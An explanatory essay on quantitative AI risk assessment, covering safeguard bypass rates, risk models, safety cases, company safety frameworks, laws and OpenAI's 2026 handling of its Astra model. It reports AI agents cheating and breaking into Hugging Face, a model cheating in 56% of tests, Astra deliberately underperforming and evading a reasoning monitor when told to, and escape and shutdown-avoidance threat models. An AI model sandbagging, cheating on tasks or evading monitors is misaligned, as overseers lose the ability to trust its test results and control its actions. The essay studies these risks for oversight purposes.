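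Finally, the analysts combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for every input, choosing likelier values more often, and calculates the resulting harm. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. For example, if two inputs are each equally likely to be 1 or 9, their product is 1 a quarter of the time, 9 half the time and 81 a quarter of the time. The average is 25, but three-quarters of the results are below 10. In each round the computer uses only one expert's answers, so it never combines one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

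### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, in which a ransomware gang attacks a small company. Collecting their estimates took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team used language models to simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

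In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. It raised all four parts of the calculation: the number of attackers, how often they tried, how often they succeeded and the damage they did. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave lower totals than the human experts and were more certain of them. That is a reason to be wary of the eight scenarios that rest on simulated answers alone.

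The most useful results show where attacks fail. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its project, ransomware gangs without AI had more trouble gaining wider access rights than moving between machines, but the order reversed with the best AI of late 2025. A company deciding which defence to strengthen can use this ranking even if the estimate of total damage is badly wrong, much as reactor owners could fix a risky valve without trusting the estimate of total meltdown risk. Halstead and Righetti (2025) used a similar model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* to study self-spreading attacks like WannaCry and NotPetya. They concluded that the main bottleneck is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without any user action, so testers know which ability to watch for.

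SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, and it advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Its team has checked different estimation methods against each other, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. But their ransomware model does have a testable implication, which is that each gang will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Firms that track cybercrime should be able to see the increase, though proving that AI caused it would be harder because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly. The team would also like to publish predictions before controlled trials of people attempting attacks with and without AI, which would be a cleaner test.

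One of the study's two indicators, Cybench, is already out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) left Cybench out of its own risk model because the best score had reached about 93%, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between strong models.

The study also doesn't use safeguard tests. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities, either because they got past its safeguards or because they modified an open model. A company therefore can't use these estimates alone to work out how much its filter reduces risk.

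### From a bypass rate to a yearly risk

In an invented example, attackers attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year. An attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time without a company's AI model and 1% of the time with its help. The attackers get past the model's filter with probability *b*, and otherwise carry on without help. The model therefore adds 20 × (0.01 − 0.002) × *b*, or 0.16*b*, successful attacks a year.

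Without the model, attackers would succeed 0.04 times a year. If testers find that *b* is 5%, the model adds 0.008 successes a year, or one every 125 years, which raises the total by a fifth. If *b* is really 50%, the model adds 0.08 a year, or one every 12.5 years, which triples the total. If the company will accept 0.01 added successes a year, *b* can be no higher than 6.25%.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
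|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | judgement, with crime records where they exist |
| Success without the model | 0.2% | judgement and past attacks |
| Success with the model | 1% | trials with and without AI for some stages, judgement for the rest |
| Chance of getting past the filter (*b*) | 5% | safeguard test |
| Limit on added successes | 0.01 a year | a decision about how much risk to accept |

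The test result of 5% may not be enough to show that *b* is below the 6.25% limit. If 5% means that testers got through in 5 of 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, even if real attackers are no better than the testers. Showing that *b* is below the limit would take many more trials.

The testers may also have measured something other than *b*, which is the chance that attackers get the help they need at any point during an attempt. Suppose 5% is the failure rate for a single disguised request. Attackers who send 20 such requests, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, succeed at least once 64% of the time. The model then adds about 0.1 successes a year, ten times the limit.

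Errors in the judged inputs matter just as much. If attackers make 200 attempts a year instead of 20, *b* can be at most 0.625%. The calculation also leaves out attackers who turn to an open model when the filter stops them.

### When inputs depend on each other

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when one cause affects several inputs. Suppose two of the 20 attempts come from skilled attackers, who get past the filter half the time, and the other attackers never do. The average *b* is still 5%. Suppose also that the model's help raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 4.6% for skilled attackers and from 0.2% to 0.6% for the others, so the average with help is still 1%. The model now adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.044, or 0.044, successes a year. That is more than five times the earlier result and well over the limit, although every average in the table is unchanged.

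Analysts can handle this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. In the example, one arrow would run from the attackers' skill to getting past the filter, and another from their skill to succeeding. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide how much risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks is too much.

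A Bayesian network also gives analysts a rule for revising their estimates. Suppose the company is 90% sure that *b* is 5%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is 9.5%, which is too high, even though the most likely value is acceptable. The company then investigates one real attack and finds that the attackers got past the filter. The chance that *b* is 50% rises from 10% to 53%, provided the company would have been just as likely to investigate an attack that the filter stopped.

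The drawback of Bayesian networks is that they need many probabilities. An effect with five yes-or-no causes needs 32. Jackson and colleagues' paper on open problems lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the main obstacles to using Bayesian networks for AI. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but it leaves out many of the connections between variables so that experts have less work to do. For example, its models don't account for the possibility that more criminals will attempt an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed.

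### Expert estimates of biological risk

Too few biological attacks have occurred to fill in most of the table, but experts can still estimate the overall effect of safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% before any increase from AI. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, then fell to 0.4% with both mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models.

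On these figures, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. This is only a rough guide, because the experts in the middle of the range may differ from question to question.

The experts estimated both the danger and how much the safeguards would reduce it. Nobody measured how well the safeguards work, whereas in the invented example *b* came from a test. The experts also considered the two safeguards together, so an AI company can't tell how much of the reduction would come from its own filter and how much from the firms that make DNA.

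Most of the experts expected AI to reach the level in the question after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in 2025. By April 2026 the best models scored about 52% on a version of the test, compared with about 22% for human experts, according to Anterola and colleagues. If the experts' other answers are right, the choice is now between the 1.5% and the 0.4%. But a virology test measures knowledge, and someone who gets excellent advice may still fail in the laboratory.

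### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept, such as the 0.01 added successes a year in the example. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it requires stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better founded, because harm is what people want to avoid. It also argues that abilities are easier to test, and that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base release decisions on the estimates.

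They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the invented example, a filter with a *b* of 5% is good enough as long as the model raises the attackers' chance of success by no more than one percentage point, to 1.2%. The company could ask experts what test score corresponds to that increase, and require a stronger filter for any model that scores higher. Its staff could then check each new model without estimating the risk from scratch.

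People still use the uncertain estimate, but earlier and less often. This protects a release decision from last-minute changes to the numbers by someone who wants a particular answer. But a mistake in the original estimate affects every later decision until someone reviews the threshold. Koessler and her co-authors would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improve, and they think regulators should eventually set the thresholds.

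### A shared threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use this approach to look for minimum thresholds that every company could share. They have the most success with cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and make assumptions about how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would increase each one. They calculate that such a model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it.

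To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. This figure has the same role as *b*, but it covers more than jailbreaks. Attackers might also use false identities, take over a customer's account or steal the model itself, so auditors would have to measure all of these.

Anterola and colleagues set most of these values themselves and present them as illustrations. They also leave out any benefit from AI that defenders use, even though nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. Their only firm conclusion from the calculation is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That is easier to accept than the $67.9 billion, because it requires cybercrime to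 rise by only 0.2%, or by 1% if the true cost is at the bottom of the range. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, because they took the $1 billion figure from a law about single incidents, and most of the harm they calculate would come from many small crimes.

The proposed threshold would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed amount of computation. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

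To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues would apply the rule only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. They prefer zero to a minimum success rate such as 5% because nobody has to defend a particular number.

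### Why the method stalls on biology and changes for AI research

Anterola and colleagues set no threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, but sophisticated attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people a successful attack kills. Existing tests mostly cover planning, where AI is already very good, and provide little evidence about the physical work. If attackers without AI already get the planning right half the time, perfect planning advice can at most double their overall chance of success.

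Trials of how much AI helps have had mixed results. In 2024, RAND found that attack plans made with AI were not significantly more workable than plans made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's trials, people with expert knowledge wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the models may have performed worse because they recognised the trial as a test. Anterola and colleagues therefore list what researchers would need to measure first, mainly how much AI helps with acquiring, preparing and releasing an agent.

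This caution is compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers. An expert can reasonably say that AI raises the risk fivefold without being able to show at which stage it does so. A government may not need to know the stage to decide whether to require DNA screening, but a company does need to know it to decide which test result should delay a release.

For AI that automates AI research, nobody can describe the routes to harm well enough to model them, so Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on speed instead. A model would cross the threshold if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the past trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

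Anthropic's models improved by about 16.4 points a year on its version of the index from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the earlier trend. To cross the threshold, the score would have had to rise by about 30 points over those 134 days.

This rule needs no estimate of harm, but by the time anyone can measure the jump, the company already has the more capable model and can use it to build the next one. Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of five because it was the least demanding level that fitted the thresholds companies had already published. That makes the rule easy for companies to accept, but a shared minimum chosen this way can't be stricter than the most permissive published threshold. The rule also doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration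 or the company bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress would leave less time to prepare for other AI risks whatever its cause.

### How a safety case uses test results

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not raise the risk of a biological attack above our limit". Narrower claims together establish the main one, and each has its own supporting evidence, which can include a risk estimate.

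*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI developer. The developer pays testers to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need to get through. It enters the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the extra effort would discourage people from misusing the AI. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer releases the AI but keeps testing the safeguards. When somebody finds an easier way past them, the risk estimate goes up, and the developer has to act before it reaches the limit.

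The UK AI Security Institute found, for example, that an expert needed seven hours to break a system's safeguards. In the uplift model, whether seven hours is long enough depends on how many would-be attackers would give up within that time. The testers can't observe that number, so the developer has to estimate it.

A safety case like this depends on five claims: the developer has found the main routes to harm, its testers have tried as hard as real attackers would, the uplift model is roughly right, the developer will notice new jailbreaks after release, and it will fix them in time. If the developer is 95% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only 77% confident that all five hold. To be 95% confident that they all hold, it would need about 99% confidence in each.

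Murray and colleagues point out that this multiplication often relies on the doubtful assumption that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the result could be anywhere from 75%, if the claims never fail together, to 95%, if they always do. The result is also not the probability that the model is safe, because the model may do no harm even if one claim is false and the argument fails.

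A more serious error is to report the conclusion of a safety case as though the argument could not be wrong. Suppose a developer concludes that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000 and is 95% confident in its argument, but the chance is 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Having outsiders look for a mistake might therefore help much more than refining the figure of 1 in 100,000, which would barely change the overall chance.

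Murray and colleagues think they can still draw confident conclusions about total risk from their ranges and simulations. The simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the final result, but it can't include uncertainty that none of them stated.

### Guesses inside the calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this approach only replaces one guess with five smaller ones. If nobody can justify a p(doom) of 10%, it isn't obvious that anyone can justify the smaller guesses either, and multiplying them produces a figure, such as $67.9 billion, that looks far more exact than it is.

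The strength of the objection depends on the inputs. Analysts can count ransomware attacks and repeat safeguard tests, but they have much less evidence about biological attacks. Even a poor estimate is easier to argue with when it is broken into parts, which a p(doom) is not. For example, a critic who thinks there are two attempts a year instead of 20 can change that number and find that the filter is good enough as long as *b* is below 62.5%.

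Breaking an estimate into parts can also make it less accurate. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader suggested asking cybersecurity experts directly how much damage a new model would do. The experts might allow for effects that SaferAI's models leave out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. SaferAI replied that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, and that older research favours narrow questions. It conceded that it had not compared the two approaches for AI.

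The reader also noticed that experts might agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total. Their disagreement would then be about the structure of the model, which the analysts had chosen. SaferAI hopes to ask both narrow and broad questions in future and use the broad answers to check the narrow ones. A large gap between them would show that something important was missing, but wouldn't identify it.

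### Missing scenarios and loss of control

People who worry most about extinction have the opposite complaint, that the models leave out the worst cases. SaferAI's choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past. Analysts can add a term to a Bayesian network for causes that nobody has thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also asked experts for average values, not how much individual attacks vary. They warn that this probably underestimates the total damage when a few enormous attacks cause most of it, as in catastrophic risks, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

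Loss of control is even harder to model because it can't happen without AI, so there is no baseline to compare against, and there are no criminal records to consult. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach. Murray and colleagues also note that a model might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, which would make the estimates based on those tests too low in every scenario at once. They expect the probability of this to matter more than any other input once analysts include it.

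Safeguard tests can't measure every step that would lead to human extinction. Anyone estimating that risk would also have to consider steps such as an AI escaping from its developer, avoiding shutdown and defeating all human resistance, and judge most of them without data. Tests could still help with the first step, escape. If a new sandbox made escape ten times less likely, extinction by that route would also become ten times less likely, whatever the probabilities of the later steps. But this holds only if the sandbox works equally well against the far more capable models that could complete those steps.

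## What AI companies and governments now require

The leading AI companies test what a new model can do, add safeguards if it has a dangerous ability, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They do this without waiting for an estimate of the whole chain of events that could lead to extinction. They describe these steps in published policies, usually called safety frameworks, and some laws now refer to those policies. A company could use probabilities to define when it will act or how much risk it will accept, but the frameworks mostly define both in words.

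### What triggers action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and describe a plausible route from it to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Because the route only has to be plausible, OpenAI can track an ability without saying how likely the harm is.

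OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

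Google DeepMind and Anthropic have frameworks too, but the three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks hardly match. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording.

| Company | Framework dated | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | April 2025 | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI (Critical) | April 2025 | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
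| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | none |

DeepMind's threshold is the only one stated as expected harm, which includes probability. But it has no figures for "sufficient" or "severe", so an outsider can't calculate whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on what the model can do, without reaching DeepMind's, which depends on how much harm the model would add.

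Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but had not yet set a threshold for them. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities and protects against their misuse, as it does with Fable 5. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell at what level of ability Anthropic has promised to take these measures.

### What counts as enough protection

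OpenAI's staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure those safeguards and what result would be good enough. They put the test results and an assessment of the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

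OpenAI requires both safeguard tests and a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't define that phrase as a probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version clearer than the previous one. It objects, however, that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be, and that without this the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

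The other two companies also leave the standard to judgement. According to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, DeepMind's senior safety councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". This closely resembles a safety case, but its main claim is hard to test until someone defines an acceptable level.

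OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is sound reasoning for one company, since safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can easily use another company's model. But if every company reasons this way, each can justify relaxing its safeguards by citing the last company that did, and standards will fall across the industry.

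### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company tightened security around the model, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

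"Cannot rule out" is a judgement of likelihood. OpenAI didn't have to think that Astra had probably reached the threshold, only that it might have. This standard makes sense when unnecessary precautions do much less harm than missing a real danger. If missing the danger would be 50 times as harmful, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2%. OpenAI gave no such figure, so outsiders can't tell how small the chance would have to be for the company to rule it out.

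OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra that already met the new requirements, while many other tasks remained paused, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Whether this satisfied the rule about halting development depends on whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. The framework had left that standard to be defined later, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was therefore working out the standard while applying it, since it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

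OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, but didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. This extends the safety case from releasing a model to training one, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had never been on sale.

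On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't rely on that score, because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

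The stronger evidence came from attacks on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

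Whether these results met the Critical threshold was a matter of judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems and the experts described successes against one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold, but it chose the more cautious reading.

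### How OpenAI decided that Astra was safe to release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to vetted security professionals through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests of writing working exploits for software flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to verify its customers' identities and detect stolen accounts.

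For everyone else, the company relies on Astra's refusals, on classifiers, and on monitors that can stop a task. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got help developing attacks. The company added defences against them. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably still exist, and aims to make them hard to find. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitors might stop legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to security.

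OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack, to see whether they would cheat as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra would never try to cheat. By the 3/*n* rule, even 300 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of 1%. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

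The monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect an attempt by Astra to hide its abilities. OpenAI had told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong.

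This weakness affects the whole framework because OpenAI tests a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs. A model that hid an ability might never reach the threshold for stronger safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical for biological weapons and below High for AI research partly because Astra scored too low on tests of those abilities. Astra hid its abilities only when told to, and there is no sign that it hid them in those tests. But OpenAI's confidence in both ratings now depends partly on how likely it thinks Astra is to hide abilities without being told to.

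OpenAI considered three catastrophic uses of Astra: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, staff assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. The assessments show whether attacks would become easier, but not how often they would happen. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The tests gave them much better evidence, but they still had to decide how much risk was left and whether to accept it.

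### How independent reviewers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under the paper's approach, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a measurable warning sign and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the sign appears. It uses a risk model to show that meeting the standard keeps the risk below the limit.

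No company came close to this. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like a pause in development.

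A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would score 75% for governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can therefore improve their governance much more than their risk estimates by copying each other, perhaps because, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, methods for estimating risk are still under development.

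The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do, and scoring involves some subjective judgement. The reviewers did the work at SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models, and adapted their criteria from a framework that one of them helped write. Critics of extinction estimates could reasonably reject a standard that expects companies to state probabilities. But the reviewers would have given credit for measurable conditions of any kind, and the companies scored low on acceptable risk partly because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead.

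The exact scores are out of date because Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI has published a second framework to comply with new laws.

### What the laws regulate

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define catastrophic risk by its outcome. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws cover risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under both laws but not as severe under the framework.

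The definition determines which risks a company must manage, but not how unlikely it must make them. SB 53 mainly regulates procedure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine for a company that violates its own framework is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the damage that makes an incident catastrophic. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It is also harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to achieve a specific test result, so the law may discourage precise promises.

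The European Union comes closer to requiring probabilities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Jackson and colleagues explain that signatories are expected to estimate large-scale risks and model how they could arise. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define the term, and experts disagree about which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that can't be compared.

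OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. The company says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. To decide whether to accept the residual risk, it sorts models into tiers based on what they can do rather than how likely they are to cause harm, and leaves a safety margin. OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which would help an auditor even without a probability estimate.

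Like the older framework, the tiers use vague words. One sign that a model has reached the middle tier for loss of control is that it can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. When told to, Astra can often evade a monitor that reads only its reasoning. But in one set of tests, a monitor that also had access to its actions caught every successful attack. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this counts as reliable evasion. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

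SB 53 and the RAISE Act use outcomes to define their scope, and SB 53 then relies on companies to write and follow their own procedures. The EU's code also requires companies to estimate risk but lets them choose the method. Unlike the FAA's rules for aircraft, none of these rules sets a maximum probability of disaster.

### Whether words are good enough

The best argument for thresholds stated in words is that companies can use them now. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within days of seeing the test results. SaferAI, by comparison, needed eight weeks to collect expert estimates for a single ransomware scenario. If OpenAI had needed to agree on a probability of catastrophe before acting, it might not have done so by the time the model was ready for release.

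Some of these thresholds are also easy to audit. Independent experts can check whether a model broke into a browser without help, and they will get the same answer even if they disagree about p(doom). A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would find it harder to dispute a working attack than to lower a guess in a risk model.

But other thresholds depend on words that each company can interpret for itself. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021. If 8% of novices who tried to make a dangerous agent succeeded with the older tools and 12% succeeded with the model, two auditors could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the extra four percentage points were meaningful.

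The answer should depend on how many people try. If 50 novices make an attempt each year, the model adds two successes a year. If one novice tries every ten years, it adds one success every 250 years. A company that uses the word "meaningful" can avoid saying which of these it believes, and two companies with the same test results can reach opposite conclusions without explaining why. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests because many are private, as Anterola and colleagues complain.

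Companies could fix part of this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework already requires staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard test. If the company published these marks before testing a model, outsiders could see whether it had lowered them to allow a release. If publishing a mark would help attackers, OpenAI could show it to an auditor in confidence. Someone would still have to explain why a filter must stop 95% of attempts rather than 90%, which requires at least a rough estimate of how many people will attack it and how much harm they could do.
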